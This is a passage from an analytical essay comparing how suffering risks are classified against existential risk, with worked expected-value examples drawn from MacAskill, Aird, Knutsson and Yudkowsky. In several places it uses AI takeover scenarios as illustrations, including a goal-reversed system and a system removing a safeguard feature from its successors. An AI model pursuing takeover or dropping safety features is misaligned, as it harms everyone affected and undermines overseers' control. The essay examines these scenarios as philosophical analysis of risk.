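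If an AI system took over and filled space with worthless structures, displacing aliens who would have used the same resources well, Earth's effect on the universe would be very negative. Strictly speaking, the definition would count this as survival too. MacAskill says that this goes against the spirit of the argument, which was not supposed to favour Flourishing merely by relabelling the prevention of AI takeover. The remedy is to move the zero of the scale down to a universe in which such AI systems take over and spread. S-risks would still fall under Flourishing, since a universe full of torment is far worse than one full of worthless structures. But someone who holds the probability view might fairly ask why relabelling is a problem for takeover and not for s-risks.

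The threshold also puts smaller suffering catastrophes in the same category as extinction. In the second essay of the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, a society that made ideal use of the Milky Way and nothing else would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. If a galaxy of suffering is as bad as an ideal galaxy is good, permanent torment throughout the Milky Way is worth about −0.00000000005. This is well within the band around 0, so it counts as a failure to survive. Torment would have to fill more than 20 million galaxies to count as survival.

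The claim that s-risks affect F does not hold for everything the original definition covers, because even one galaxy of torment would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far, yet it would hardly change F. The claim fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's later definition better, because that definition requires suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. If there were a 1 per cent chance of suffering in all 20 billion galaxies, expected future suffering would be 200 million galaxies' worth, and a single galaxy would probably be too little to qualify.

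### Whether the scale argument carries over

MacAskill and Trammell use the model to argue that far more value is at stake in Flourishing than in Surviving. They illustrate this with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, so that the expected value is 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives

0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081,

a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives

0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088,

a gain of 0.008. A point of F is therefore worth eight times as much as a point of S. The ratio is simply S divided by F, because the gain from improving one factor is proportional to the size of the other.

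They prefer to compare equal proportional reductions in the two problems. Cutting the 20 per cent risk of not surviving by a hundredth raises S by 0.002 and expected value by 0.0002. Cutting the 90 per cent shortfall in F by a hundredth raises F by 0.009 and expected value by 0.0072, which is 36 times as large a gain. MacAskill also compares solving each problem completely. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, while eliminating the shortfall in Flourishing would add 72 per cent. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain.

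These ratios are sensitive to the inputs. The proportional ratio is only 1.9 with S at 65 per cent and F at 50 per cent, but 9,801 with S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent. MacAskill leans towards the higher end and settles on around 100.

The shortfall of 90 per cent includes everything that separates the expected future from a best feasible one, and suffering might account for very little of it, so none of these numbers measures how important s-risks are. If the future were certain to be pleasant but only a tenth as good as it could be, F would be 10 per cent and the ratio would still be 36, but there would be no s-risks to prevent.

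Much of the case for a low F is about futures of this kind, which are pleasant but fall short. In one toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The model shows how a few ordinary flaws can remove most of the available value. But a product of positive numbers is never negative, so the model cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing.

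Applying the scale argument to s-risks requires an estimate of their share of the shortfall. Suppose that, given survival, there is a 5 per cent chance of a future that contains only suffering and is worth −0.5. The other futures contain no suffering and bring F up to 0.1. The bad future lowers F by 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, so replacing it with an empty one would add 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02 to expected value. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, which is also 0.02. In this example, s-risks and the risk of not surviving are equally large problems, and the ratio is 1 instead of 36.

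This assumes that suffering and happiness count equally. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods. The table shows how the example changes with the weight.

| Weight of suffering | Value of the bad future | F | Gain from replacing it with an empty future | Gain from making survival certain |
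|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 10 | −5 | −0.125 | 0.2 | −0.025 |

At a weight of four, preventing the suffering is worth 16 times as much as making survival certain. At a weight of ten, F is negative and making survival certain does harm. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that the importance of s-risks depends heavily on their probability and the weight given to suffering, neither of which the scale argument includes.

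(There is an oddity in the fourth column. An empty future counts as a failure to survive, so if events this century decided the matter, replacing torment with emptiness would lower S from 0.8 to 0.76. F would rise by enough to make up for this, and S × F comes out right. But a person who looked only at S would think that something had gone wrong.)

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, because otherwise it would be better to lower S than to raise it. This assumption matters for their comparison but less for the quality view itself. The gain from raising F depends on S, which cannot be negative, so improving the future given survival is worthwhile even if one expects that future to be bad. Raising F is therefore sound advice even for the person who scored a future of suffering at −10, for whom Greaves's test and maxipok both failed.

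### What the essays say about futures of negative value

*Better Futures* is mainly about making good futures better. MacAskill says that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do to reduce these risks. He suspects, with little confidence, that work on gaining more of the upside is generally more important. He thinks that suffering deserves only moderately more weight than happiness and that s-risks are hard to reduce, and he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

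Still, the essays discuss futures worth less than nothing several times, and threats are one way such futures could arise. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with different values could make the future much better by trading with one another, but that threats might undermine this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Such a threat could cause astronomical suffering if carried out on a large enough scale, even in a civilisation that had avoided extinction and contained many well-meaning people.

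The essays also show how a small proportion of suffering could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Some moral views add up good things and bad things separately and cap how much each total can count. Suppose that a happy and free society around one star gets halfway to the limit for good things, and that bad things count symmetrically. If a civilisation spans all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, the good is close to its limit. But one star system's worth of bad gets halfway to the other limit, so the future loses about half of its value. On such a view, preventing a tiny proportion of suffering in a flourishing civilisation could be one of the most valuable ways of raising F.

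Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any limit on how bad things can get, since one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger. They show how this matters by comparing three views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third. On the third view, a 1 in 100,000 chance of that future would lower F by 0.1, which would reduce F to zero in the scale calculation. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that views like the third may favour extinction.

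They then compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant but modest utopia in our solar system, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The expected values below assume that the near-best future is worth 1 and that the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

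| View | Modest utopia | Worst future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limit in both directions | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Someone unsure which view is right needs a way to combine them, and the choice of method can reverse the answer. If the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is the same size under all three views, a simple average makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method, partly because each view's influence would then depend on how large the universe turned out to be. If the views are instead scaled to have the same spread of values, the cautious option wins narrowly. They also try comparing the views in pairs, which gives the view without limits the most influence. The ambitious option then wins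 easily, despite its one-in-ten chance of dystopia.

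## The case for giving s-risks a category of their own

Under the probability view, a future is either a catastrophe or not, while under the quality view it has a single net value. A future that is wonderful for most of its inhabitants and unbearable for an enormous minority does not clearly fit either view. It may not count as a catastrophe under the first, and under the second the majority's happiness cancels out the minority's suffering. People who want a separate category for s-risks think suffering on this scale needs attention whatever else the future contains.

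### Three overlapping circles

In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Aird draws suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes as partly overlapping circles, with a third circle for global catastrophes. The partial overlap avoids two mistakes that Aird describes as common: discussing s-risks as if they were unrelated to existential risks, and treating all s-risks as existential risks.

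Aird uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but collapses beyond recovery or gets stuck in a dystopia. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković loosely define a global catastrophe as one that does serious damage to human well-being around the world, with a vague threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. A Venn diagram of s-risks, existential catastrophes and global catastrophes has seven regions, and the table gives an example of each.

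| Suffering catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | A pandemic kills ten million people, and the world recovers |
| No | Yes | Yes | A pandemic kills everyone |
| No | Yes | No | Humans willingly replace themselves with machines that cannot feel anything |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An AI system kills everyone, then runs huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer |
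| Yes | Yes | No | A contented society spreads suffering wild animals to countless planets and never sees this as a problem |
| Yes | No | Yes | A war kills a hundred million people, and the winner goes on to torment vast numbers of digital minds in one corner of a thriving galaxy |
| Yes | No | No | A peaceful civilisation contains vast suffering and far vaster happiness |

Some of these catastrophes would not look like disasters to the people living through them. The society that spreads wild animals is what Ord calls a desired dystopia, because its members approve of how things are going. No one has to die and the economy doesn't have to shrink, so it isn't a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense. Aird also mentions the more speculative possibility that human extinction might itself be a suffering catastrophe, if there are huge numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the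 universe whom humans could one day have helped.

The argument against treating s-risks as a subset of existential risks depends on the last two rows, where there is a suffering catastrophe but no existential one. Aird's example is the Center on Long-Term Risk's universe of one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Such a universe could still be an existential catastrophe, even though the happiness outweighs the suffering. If a universe full of happiness is worth 1 and one full of suffering is worth −1, the mixed universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A civilisation that could have filled the universe with happiness would have achieved only half of what was possible.

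A reader asked Aird why one of the diagrams classed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as a failed continuation. Aird replied that destroying humanity's potential essentially means losing the chance of a future close to the best possible one, and that a future with astronomical suffering is probably not close to it. By this standard, the universe that is three quarters happy could be an existential catastrophe even for somebody who thinks it well worth having. That could be clearly ruled out only if so much happiness were impossible without the suffering. A future with a much smaller proportion of suffering is a better example.

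The overlap also depends on one's moral theory. Aird says that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of almost eliminating suffering might be an existential catastrophe. The last two rows would then be empty, and every s-risk would also be an existential risk.

The diagrams give anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering a good reason to reject the claim that every s-risk is an existential risk. They are a weaker argument against the quality view, which already covers mixed futures. Anyone who wants to show that the quality view is inadequate has to explain what is wrong with letting happiness and suffering offset each other.

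### Labels that are too broad

Longtermists have also argued about whether "s-risk" and "existential risk" each group together outcomes that differ too much in importance. Some extend the objection about headaches, complaining that the original definition of s-risk puts a near-utopia with rare headaches in the same category as a universe where everybody is constantly tortured. They say existential risk avoids this problem because its definition refers to humanity's potential, so any loss drastic enough to qualify is a very large part of what was at stake.

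They illustrate this by imagining a definition of existential risk modelled on the original definition of s-risk. It would cover any loss of value much larger than all the value there has been on Earth so far. If a delay of a few minutes meant that a civilisation settled one fewer of the 10²⁰ star systems it could have settled, the loss might well qualify. But nobody would put this in the same category as extinction.

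The complaint doesn't assume that happiness matters. Even someone who cares only about suffering should pay almost no attention to the rare headaches if universal torture is a real possibility. The same applies to severe suffering that affects a tiny proportion of beings. If there is a realistic chance of a future where one being in a hundred is tortured, a future where one in a billion is tortured will have little influence on that person's priorities. So we can know that something is an s-risk in the original sense without knowing whether it would be an important part of the history of suffering.

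Defenders of suffering-focused views accept much of this but say they find the term "existential risk" just as frustrating, because it groups painless extinction with permanent dystopia as if the two were of roughly similar importance. That makes sense to someone who thinks the main loss in both cases is a wonderful future. But to someone who thinks the absence of happy people is little or no loss, extinction may be neutral or even welcome, while a permanent dystopia is the worst thing that could happen.

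A numerical example shows what is at issue. Suppose that a future contains 10³⁰ lives, of which one in a million is miserable. There are then

10³⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10²⁴ miserable lives.

Roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so this future would contain about ten trillion miserable lives for each of them. (The original definition also counts animal suffering. If insects can suffer, Earth's past may contain far more suffering than human history suggests, and the example might need a larger population.) Yet 99.9999 per cent of the lives in this future are good, a far higher proportion than most people would expect of any society today. Althaus and Gloor gave a more extreme example in 2016, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. They called this an s-risk but not an existential risk.

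Under the Center's later definition, which compares suffering with expected future suffering, the answer depends on what else might happen. Suppose the mixed future has a 50 per cent chance, a future in which all 10³⁰ lives are miserable has a small chance, and the remaining possibilities contain no misery.

| Chance of the hellish future | Expected number of miserable lives | Misery in the mixed future, as a share of this |
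|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10²⁸ | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 67% |
| 1 in a billion | 5 × 10²³ | 200% |

If the hellish future has a 1 per cent chance, the misery in the mixed future is too small a share of expected suffering to be significant, so the mixed future would not count as a suffering catastrophe, as critics of the original definition wanted. But if the chance of the hellish future fell to one in a billion, the same mixed future would become a suffering catastrophe, although nobody in it would be worse off. This is reasonable if the label is meant to guide priorities, since people should turn to smaller problems once they have dealt with the largest, but it is a drawback if the label is meant to describe how bad an outcome is.

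Gloor allows that, even on the later definition, s-risks may be negligible for people who think a utopia exactly makes up for a dystopia of the same size. If they expect far more happiness than suffering, an amount of suffering that is large relative to expected suffering could still be small relative to everything else at stake.

The later definition addresses the complaint about "s-risk" reasonably well, but not the one about "existential risk". A person who is indifferent to painless extinction but horrified by a permanent dystopia still needs separate words for them. This seems a better argument for a separate category than the overlap between the circles, because it is based on a difference in what people want to prevent.

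### How the weight of suffering changes the classification

People can agree on every fact about a mixed future and still classify it differently. Let a future in which everybody has a good life be worth 1, and let a miserable life count for w times as much as a good one. If a fraction m of the lives are miserable, the future is worth

(1 − m) − w × m.

An empty future is worth 0 on this scale. The table compares the future in which one life in a million is miserable with the Center's example, treated here as a future in which one life in four is miserable.

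| Weight of a miserable life | One in a million miserable | One in four miserable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999998 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.999996 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999989 | −1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.000001 | −249,999.25 |

The first row uses the weights of a symmetric total view, which adds up happiness and suffering and weighs them equally. On that view both futures are good, and the first is almost perfect. A future becomes worse than an empty one when the weight on suffering exceeds the number of good lives for every miserable life. In the Center's example this happens just above 3, so someone who gave suffering four times as much weight as happiness would prefer an empty universe. The other future remains better than extinction until the weight reaches about a million.

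A person can therefore be strongly suffering-focused, giving suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness, and still think that the future with one miserable life in a million is very good, worth about 0.999 of a perfect one. On their weighting, it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe either. If a perfect future were otherwise certain, and losing half of the expected value were enough to qualify under Greaves's definition, they would have to give suffering about half a million times as much weight as happiness for it to count as one. But they could also think that rescuing the 10²⁴ miserable lives was one of the most important things anyone could do.

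For some moral theories, no finite weight gives the right answer. Theories in population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of lives, disagree about extinction. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses three of them: negative utilitarianism, the procreation asymmetry and total utilitarianism. On the simplest form of negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so the future with 10²⁴ miserable lives is worse than an empty one, however many happy lives it also contains.

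The procreation asymmetry, a more widely shared idea, holds that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy life does not make it better. Many people find this plausible when they think about having children. A couple who know their child would live in agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple who would have a happy child seem to have no comparable duty to do so.

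Someone who accepts the asymmetry doesn't have to prefer extinction to the mixed future. Extinction is better if "does not make the world better" means that each happy life has a value of exactly 0, because the miserable lives then count against the mixed future and the happy ones add nothing. But one could instead hold that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good as before. A future that contains such lives might then be impossible to rank against an empty one, even though it also contains misery. Accepting the asymmetry does, however, mean giving up the usual argument that extinction would be a disaster because so many happy people would never exist.

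These disagreements support having a category defined by suffering alone. Whether a mixed future is an existential catastrophe, or better or worse than extinction, depends on how much weight one gives to suffering, but a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian can agree that it contains 10²⁴ miserable lives. The Center says that preventing such suffering seems valuable on all plausible moral views, though they might differ on how important it is.

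### Knutsson on risks and disasters

The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further and questions whether extinction and lost potential are the right comparisons for s-risks. In a 2025 paper, he considers four "purported" disasters together: extinction, astronomical suffering, the failure to create positive value, and personal disasters such as a serious illness. He calls them purported because "disaster" and "risk" are words for bad things, so applying them already involves a moral judgement.

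He starts from the ethics of risk, which concerns when it is acceptable to expose others to danger, rather than from a general theory such as utilitarianism. On this approach, imposing a risk counts morally against an action, and a larger benefit to somebody else is not enough to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent. Imposing a risk is worse if the possible harm is severe, if the people exposed to it have no say, if others would get the benefit, or if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad.

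Knutsson illustrates the last point with a driver who finds a badly injured person and speeds them to hospital to save them from chronic pain. This slightly endangers pedestrians, but most people would think it right. Speeding merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be much harder to defend.

He then considers a future in which nobody creates the happy lives that could have existed. In his view this is no disaster, because a lifeless planet isn't in a terrible state and nothing terrible happens if it stays lifeless. But settling space to create more happiness has all the features that make imposing a risk troubling. The settlers would endanger future beings who cannot consent, the possible suffering is extreme, and the happiness would be a pure benefit.

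The people who would suffer in a terrible long-run future would also not be the ones who would benefit from a good one, because the two futures would differ so much that they would probably contain different people. The victims could not console themselves that they had taken a gamble they might have won, because they would never have existed in the good future.

Knutsson treats extinction as a combination of other concerns rather than a separate one. The deaths and suffering of people alive at the time are personal disasters, which everyone should take as seriously as any other deaths. He treats the absence of future happy people the same way as the lifeless planet. The survival of a species or a culture might also have some impersonal value, though he doubts it, and anyone who believes it does would still have to weigh that value against the suffering of individuals. This contradicts Parfit's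 judgement about the two nuclear wars, because for Knutsson ten billion deaths differ from ten million only in quantity.

Astronomical suffering is an enormous number of personal disasters, possibly more intense than any today. An s-risk therefore has more in common with famine or chronic pain than with the loss of a very good future. This is a strong reason to treat s-risks separately from extinction, but it also weakens the case for putting them entirely in their own category, since they differ from present suffering mainly in scale and intensity.

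Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. A measure that only makes survival more likely would fail this condition if survival carries some risk of a suffering catastrophe and extinction carries none. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a 5 per cent chance of a suffering catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of a suffering catastrophe is then 4 per cent. Raising the chance of survival to 81 per cent would raise the overall chance to 4.05 per cent. To meet Knutsson's condition, the measure would also have to lower the chance of a catastrophe given survival from 5 per cent to about 4.94 per cent.

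A disaster shelter would probably fail this test. Preventing a war between great powers might pass, because such conflicts are among the main risk factors for s-risks. Knutsson also suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression to recover and defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now and might make later wars less rewarding for the aggressor.

Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that people should be doing something more important. Some may think that anyone with proper empathy would help those who are suffering today, even if preventing s-risks would reduce more suffering in total. Knutsson disagrees, though he thinks present suffering deserves substantial resources.

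A deeper objection is that his treatment of happiness is too dismissive. Someone can agree that a lifeless planet wrongs nobody and still think it would be better with a flourishing population. The reason to create any one happy person might be much weaker than the reason to prevent a miserable life. But a future could contain 10³⁰ people, and even a weak reason could become very strong when multiplied by that number. Knutsson's account of pure benefits gives grounds for caution about imposing risks, but it doesn't refute this argument unless happy lives count for nothing or cannot be added up.

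Knutsson's principles may also rule out too much. Any child might suffer terribly, cannot consent to being born, and on his account may receive only a pure benefit from a happy life. Having children therefore shares several of the features that trouble him about space settlement, though on a far smaller scale. He might accept this, since he describes not creating beings as "an exceptionally effective way" of sparing them personal disasters. Most people would not, and they will probably conclude that the chance of a good life can sometimes justify the risk of a bad one. They would then have to weigh the happiness in a mixed future against the suffering after all.

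### Fates worse than death

A narrower category may suit people who are worried about hellish futures but not about rare suffering in excellent ones. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an advanced AI system does something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He calls such an outcome a "fate worse than death". The idea can also apply to other causes, such as a permanent and cruel dictatorship.

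We identify an s-risk by estimating an amount of suffering, but a hyperexistential risk by comparing a whole outcome with the death of everyone. The future with one miserable life in a million is a suffering catastrophe in the original sense, but it is not hyperexistential, because on most moral views it is far better than extinction.

There can also be a fate worse than death without an s-risk. Suppose an AI system killed all but a thousand people, tormented those thousand until they died, and filled the universe with paperclips. This outcome is worse than the paperclips alone and so fits Yudkowsky's wording, but it involves far less suffering than Earth has already seen. Requiring a fate worse than death on an astronomical scale would exclude such cases. Even then, people who think there are great evils besides suffering, such as injustice or degradation, might count some outcomes as hyperexistential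 that are not s-risks.

The narrower category avoids the complaints about both older labels because it excludes painless extinction and a near-utopia with occasional headaches. But its boundary depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. The Center's hypothetical universe, which is one quarter suffering, is hyperexistential for someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness, but not for someone who weighs them equally. Both could agree that it contains astronomical suffering, so "s-risk" remains the more useful term when they want to work together.

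Yudkowsky also argues that hyperexistential risks call for different precautions. If an AI system contained an exact description of human values and tried to fulfil them, a single error that reversed its goal would make it seek what humans most want to avoid. Someone trying to extort the system would also know exactly what to threaten.

Designers might try to protect against a reversal of an AI system's goal by making something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, the outcome the system rates worst. If the goal were reversed, the system would then cover the universe in paper instead of tormenting anyone. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work, because the system would have a reason to leave such an odd feature out of its successors. He thinks early systems would be safer with limited tasks and no detailed description of outcomes that people consider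 worse than death.

He believes that this kind of separation is feasible because, although any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, only a few designs would aim for a hyperexistential catastrophe. Daniel's example of a paperclip maximiser that runs suffering simulations casts doubt on this. The system could create vast suffering without any description of human values or a goal of causing harm. Keeping such descriptions out of AI systems might prevent some agential s-risks, but it would do little about suffering that arises as a by-product of an unrelated goal.

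## How the same action is counted under each model

People who hold these three views can agree on everything an action would do and still describe its benefits differently. This is harmless as long as each counts all the benefits. But longtermists use simplified formulas, and a formula that puts s-risks in the wrong group can leave out nearly all the good an action does.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

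The most explicit formula comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which somebody wastes the time or money the action would take. P is the probability that there is no existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future given that there is none. An action can change either or both, so P_x and K_x are the figures with the action, and P_b and K_b are those at baseline.

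Suppose that a future with a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value is then P_x × K_x with the action and P_b × K_b without it. Adding and subtracting P_x × K_b splits the difference into two parts:

P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's impact into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what a future that avoids catastrophe would have been worth without the action. The trajectory impact comes from changing how good those futures are.

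One example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without extinction or the government is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04. It is still an improvement under maxipok, which counts only the existential impact.

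The exact split is partly a matter of convention, since one could equally value the change in P at the new K and the change in K at the old P. The world government would then have an existential impact of 0.0095 and a trajectory impact of −0.0495, and the total would still be −0.04.

A more important assumption is that catastrophe is worth 0. If every catastrophe instead had the same value, h, the first part would become (P_x − P_b)(K_b − h), and setting the zero of the scale at h would restore the original formula. MacAskill and Assadi do something similar when they chart the two impacts, showing expected value "relative to a scenario with a guarantee of catastrophe". But no choice of zero will work if some catastrophes are much worse than others and an action makes the worst ones rarer or milder.

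Whether this is a flaw in the two-part formula depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by the paper's publisher, Forethought, defines an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". A future of torment is far worse than that, so it is not a catastrophe under this definition, and the formula handles it correctly. Greaves starts from the idea of an event about as bad as premature extinction "(or worse)", which groups extinction and torment together. The formula gives wrong answers with a broad definition like hers.

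### Three ways to reduce the suffering

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the future is certain to belong to one of three groups.

| Group | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero futures | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hellish futures | 0.01 | −2 | −0.02 |
| Good futures | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.079 |
| All futures | 1 | | 0.059 |

The near-zero group includes extinction and worlds run by machines that cannot feel anything. The good futures are pleasant but achieve only a tenth of the feasible value. The hellish futures are unlikely, but each is twice as bad as the best feasible future is good.

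Now consider three actions that reduce the suffering in different ways.

Action A moves 0.005 of probability from hellish futures to good ones, for example by stopping a sadistic ruler from taking over a civilisation that would otherwise have done well. Each unit of probability moved is worth 2.1, so the gain is 0.005 × 2.1 = 0.0105.

Action B moves 0.005 of probability from hellish futures to near-zero ones. Yudkowsky's proposal for keeping descriptions of terrible outcomes out of AI systems would be an example if it meant that a system that went wrong would kill everyone painlessly rather than torment them. The gain is 0.005 × 2 = 0.010.

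Action C leaves the probabilities unchanged but halves the badness of the hellish futures, from −2 to −1, perhaps by ensuring that they contain half as many victims. The gain is 0.01 × 1 = 0.010.

A is slightly better than B and C. The difference of 0.0005 is the value of the good futures A makes possible. Nearly all the benefit of A, and all the benefit of B and C, comes from reducing torment.

### If the hellish futures count as survival

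In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a hellish future is one in which humanity has survived, because its value is far from zero. Surviving is therefore 0.01 + 0.79 = 0.80 at baseline, and Flourishing is

(0.079 − 0.02) / 0.80 = 0.07375.

| | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.07375 | 0.059 | |
| Action A | 0.80 | 0.0869 | 0.0695 | 0.0105 |
| Action B | 0.795 | 0.0868 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
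| Action C | 0.80 | 0.08625 | 0.069 | 0.010 |

All three gains are correct. If S and F replace P and K in MacAskill and Assadi's formula, the benefits of actions A and C are entirely trajectory impact. Action B has a trajectory impact of about 0.0104 and an existential impact of about −0.0004, because it replaces futures that count as survival with futures that do not.

Someone who followed maxipok and classified futures this way would consider only S, so they would be indifferent to A and C and oppose B.

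### If they count as catastrophes

Under the probability view, the hellish futures count as catastrophes, along with extinction. The baseline probability of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.79, and the expected value of a future without catastrophe is 0.10.

Action A raises P to 0.795 and leaves K at 0.10, so its value under the two-part formula is 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, a twenty-first of the good it does. Of actions B and C, one replaces a terrible catastrophe with a much less terrible one, and the other makes a terrible catastrophe milder. Neither makes a catastrophe less likely or improves the good futures, so P and K don't change and both actions have a value of zero under the formula.

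It would also give A the same credit as an action that moved 0.005 from near-zero futures to good ones, for example by preventing some extinctions. That action really would be worth 0.0005. A's credit would remain 0.0005 even if the hellish futures were a million times worse, because the calculation doesn't include their value.

Moving the zero of the scale makes little difference here. The expected value of the future given catastrophe is −0.02 / 0.21, or about −0.095. If this value is taken as zero, the existential impact of A rises to about 0.001, still less than a tenth of the true gain, and that of B and C remains zero.

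What is missing is a third term. Let H be the expected value of the future given that there is a catastrophe. The catastrophes then contribute (1 − P) × H to expected value, and the full formula is

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b) + [(1 − P_x) H_x − (1 − P_b) H_b].

The part in square brackets is the change in the catastrophes' contribution. In this example, each of the three actions halves that contribution from its baseline of −0.02 to −0.01.

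| Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Change in the catastrophes' contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The totals now match those from S × F. So someone who holds the probability view can value all three actions correctly, but only by tracking how bad catastrophes are as well as how likely they are.

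Risk analysts do this routinely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause human extinction, points out that the probability of extinction isn't the only number that matters, because the expected loss also depends on the average loss if the event happens. For the hellish futures in the example, the expected loss relative to an empty future is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Actions A and B halve the probability, and C halves the average loss, so all three bring the expected loss down to 0.01. (A's extra 0.0005 comes from creating good futures, which a measure of loss doesn't cover.)

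### Catastrophes that people might escape

The third term can matter even when no one is suffering on an astronomical scale. Take a totalitarian world government like the one Greaves imagines, with a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it and humanity goes on to a future worth 0.8. Otherwise the future is worth 0. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a takeover, a plan that raised the chance of a successful revolt to 2 per cent would be worth

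0.10 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0008.

Which term this appears in depends on how one defines a catastrophe. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by what actually happens, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On this definition, a takeover that ended in a successful revolt would not have been an existential catastrophe, so the plan makes catastrophe less likely.

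Under the expected-value definition she prefers, the takeover counts as a catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape. The plan doesn't prevent any takeovers or improve futures without takeovers, so its existential impact and trajectory impact are both zero, and all of its benefit is in the third term.

There is good reason to prefer the second definition, since otherwise nobody could be sure that a takeover was a catastrophe until it was too late to act. But combined with the two-part formula, this definition implies that it is worthless to help people escape from a dystopia or to rescue the victims of a regime that practises torture on a vast scale.

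### If they have a category of their own

The third view can simply keep the hellish futures separate. In the example, the expected value is then

(probability of a good future × its value) + (probability of a hellish future × its value).

The near-zero futures contribute nothing, so they have no term. Action B now lowers the probability in the second bracket, and C makes the value there less negative. Action A changes the probabilities in both brackets. The gains are again 0.0105, 0.010 and 0.010.

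This version shows most clearly where the benefits come from. It also avoids the question of whether B lowers the probability of survival, which is unrelated to the reason for taking B.

### Why complete accounts agree

The three views describe the same action differently but arrive at the same total, because making catastrophe less likely and making the future better are fundamentally the same kind of change.

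Greaves says in passing that the values of possible worlds are fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing probabilities. A possible world here is a complete description of how everything goes, so a better world would be a different world. An action can therefore only make some worlds more likely and others less likely.

Action C changes probabilities once the hellish futures are described in more detail. Some have more victims and are worth −2, while others have fewer and are worth −1. Action C moves 0.01 of probability from the first kind to the second. It looked like a change in quality only because the original description put both kinds in one group.

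Conversely, one can describe every change as a change in quality. If all futures, including extinction, are put in a single group, the probability of being in that group is always 1, and the group's average value is the expected value of the future. Preventing extinction then improves the average quality of the future, just as curing a disease or freeing a slave does.

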